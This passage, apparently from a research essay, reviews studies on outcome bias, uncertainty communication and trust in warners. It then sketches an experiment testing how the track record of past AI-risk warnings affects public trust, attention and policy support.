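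Their worry has some basis. Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a decision to warn less justified if the danger had not materialised, although the warner could not have known how things would turn out. Even judges and lawyers showed this effect, which psychologists call outcome bias. But people who blame someone for the last warning may still act on the next one, just as a shopkeeper who is angry about boarding up the windows for nothing may still board them up when another hurricane approaches.

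Saying how unlikely the danger is seems to help. In a further study, when the disaster didn't happen, people blamed the warner less and trusted them more if the warner had given its probability. This reaction is sensible, by the same calculation as for Breznitz's cancelled shocks. A listener who starts 90% sure that the warner is honest should drop only to 89.5% after a 5% warning with no disaster, compared with about 47% after a 90% warning. Even after twenty separate 5% warnings with no disaster, the listener's trust should still be about 76%.

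All twenty warnings would count as false alarms under the rules weather services use. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay about AI warnings, argues for scoring predictions instead. Someone whose 5% risks come true about one time in twenty would then have an excellent record. But such a record takes a long time to build, and nobody can build one for predictions of extinction.

The essay also suggests that people who see real risks from AI are probably afraid to mention them, because everyone assumes that a movement gets only one chance to raise the alarm. If so, fear of blame has the same effect as raising a detector's trigger level. The public hears fewer false alarms but also fewer true ones, and nobody counts the warnings people withhold.

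Caviola and colleagues recommend letting experts warn anonymously, with their evidence and expertise made public but not their names, which should produce more warnings. But the audience can't judge an anonymous expert's track record unless whoever runs the system records how accurate each contributor's past warnings were. The researchers also found that people are much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster once someone else has done so. Hundreds of AI researchers have already signed public warnings, so the next researcher to do so probably has less to fear than the first did.

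### When a prediction fails

Research on COVID-19 comes closer to showing how a failed prediction affects trust in its source. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. Half heard that the vaccine was 60% effective and that the government could lift restrictions. The other half heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure closer to 40%.

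The two groups trusted the representative equally at first, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. The correction reduced trust in both groups, but more in the group that had heard the confident version, which ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower. That group's willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, though the final gap between the groups was only 0.20 standard deviations and not quite significant.

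No group saw the announcement confirmed, so the experiment shows that confidence makes an error more damaging, but not how much damage the error itself did. The confident representative also promised more, and the mistake was false reassurance, which is closer to a missed event than to a false alarm. People may resent missed events and false alarms differently. Visitors to the German weather service, for example, gave worse grades to missed events.

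Batteux and colleagues describe similar tests in other fields, with mixed results. People found intelligence forecasters more credible and less blameworthy after a terrorist attack if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty, but expressing uncertainty made no difference after an unlikely geological event. When forecasts of investment returns proved wrong, investors lost more trust in forecasters who had sounded certain, but they did not take their money out. Surveys after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran found the same split between trust and behaviour.

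In five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, Kreps and Kriner found that emphasising the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections could reduce trust in science in some contexts. Downplaying the uncertainty raised support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal of the projections could weaken that gain or even damage trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review, reports that people may distrust a number slightly more if the source merely says it is uncertain than if the source gives a range.

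Admitting a mistake afterwards may also help. In another experiment, people trusted scientists more, and were more willing to see the government fund their work, when the scientists admitted being wrong after a failed replication than when they refused to admit it or said nothing. Breznitz's excuses did not restore the credibility of his threats, but he was explaining why the threat had been reasonable, not admitting a mistake.

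The closest design to a test of how a warner's record affects trust comes from climate research. *Preregistration* (2026), a research plan from April, describes an experiment on 20 ways to strengthen Americans' trust in climate scientists. One group will read a news article reporting that even old climate models, despite some flaws, predicted global warming remarkably well. The control group will read about neckties, baseball or dancing. This should show whether a good record builds trust. No group will read about failed predictions, so the experiment can't test whether a bad record destroys trust.

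### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have told people how often past warnings about AI came true and then measured their response to a new one, though such an experiment would not be hard to run.

Researchers would collect a large pool of real warnings and predictions about AI whose outcomes are not in dispute. The pool could include predictions that models would reach a certain test score by a certain date, and reported behaviours that other researchers had tried to reproduce, but not warnings of extinction. Each participant would read ten items from the pool and how each turned out. In one group two of the ten would have come true, in another five, and in a third eight. Drawing the ten at random for each person would keep a few memorable cases from deciding the result. Afterwards, participants should be told that the researchers had chosen the mix.

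A fourth group would read ten warnings without their outcomes, because a warning can reduce some of the trust people have in its source even if nobody knows it to be false. *Preregistration* cites a study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change their ways. Comparison with a control group that read about baseball would not separate that effect from the effect of the record.

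Everyone would then see the same new warning. The researchers should ask people how many of the next ten such warnings they expect to come true, which measures perceived reliability. They should ask separately how dangerous people think AI is. A message about experts can change both beliefs at once. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 participants, examined how telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change also shapes their view of the scientists.

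To measure attention, the survey could let people choose between reading the full warning and spending the time on a task that pays a few pence. People who skip the warning should stay in the sample, since skipping is the behaviour of interest. To measure policy support, the survey could describe a policy that imposes a small burden, such as a duty to report incidents, and one that imposes a large burden, such as a pause in development. If people weigh these burdens, a bad warning record should reduce support for the pause first.

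A single new warning can't reveal what rule individuals follow, because a gradual change in a group's average could come from matching or from people with different response thresholds. A second part would therefore have each person choose whether to read ten warnings from each of three sources, whose past warnings had come true 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. The four views predict different patterns:

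| View | What each person should do |
|---|---|
| False alarms reduce credibility | Believe the less reliable sources less, by degrees |
| People match reliability | Read about two, five and eight of the ten warnings |
| People weigh costs | Read nearly all or nearly none from each source, switching at a personal threshold |
| False alarms do little harm | Read about as many from every source |

Ten warnings per source are enough to tell the second and third patterns apart. If a source's reliability is 50%, someone who reads its warnings at that same rate has only a 0.2% chance of reading all ten or none and being mistaken for someone with a threshold. With five warnings, that chance would be 6%.

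The number of participants needed depends on which view the researchers want to test. Matching predicts a 30-point gap in the share of people who read a warning between the groups with two and five true warnings out of ten, which about 40 people per group would be enough to detect. A drop of 0.2 standard deviations, as Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found in their climate game, would require about 390 per group. Detecting a five-point difference in policy support would require roughly 1,600 per group, or 6,400 people for all four.

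Even 1,600 people per group may be too few. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed attitudes, by between one and four percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. If a bad record changes support for AI policy by only two points, researchers would need about 9,800 people per group to detect it reliably. With 1,600 per group, a finding of no difference would still be consistent with a drop of about three and a half points, so it could rule out matching but not a small cry-wolf effect.
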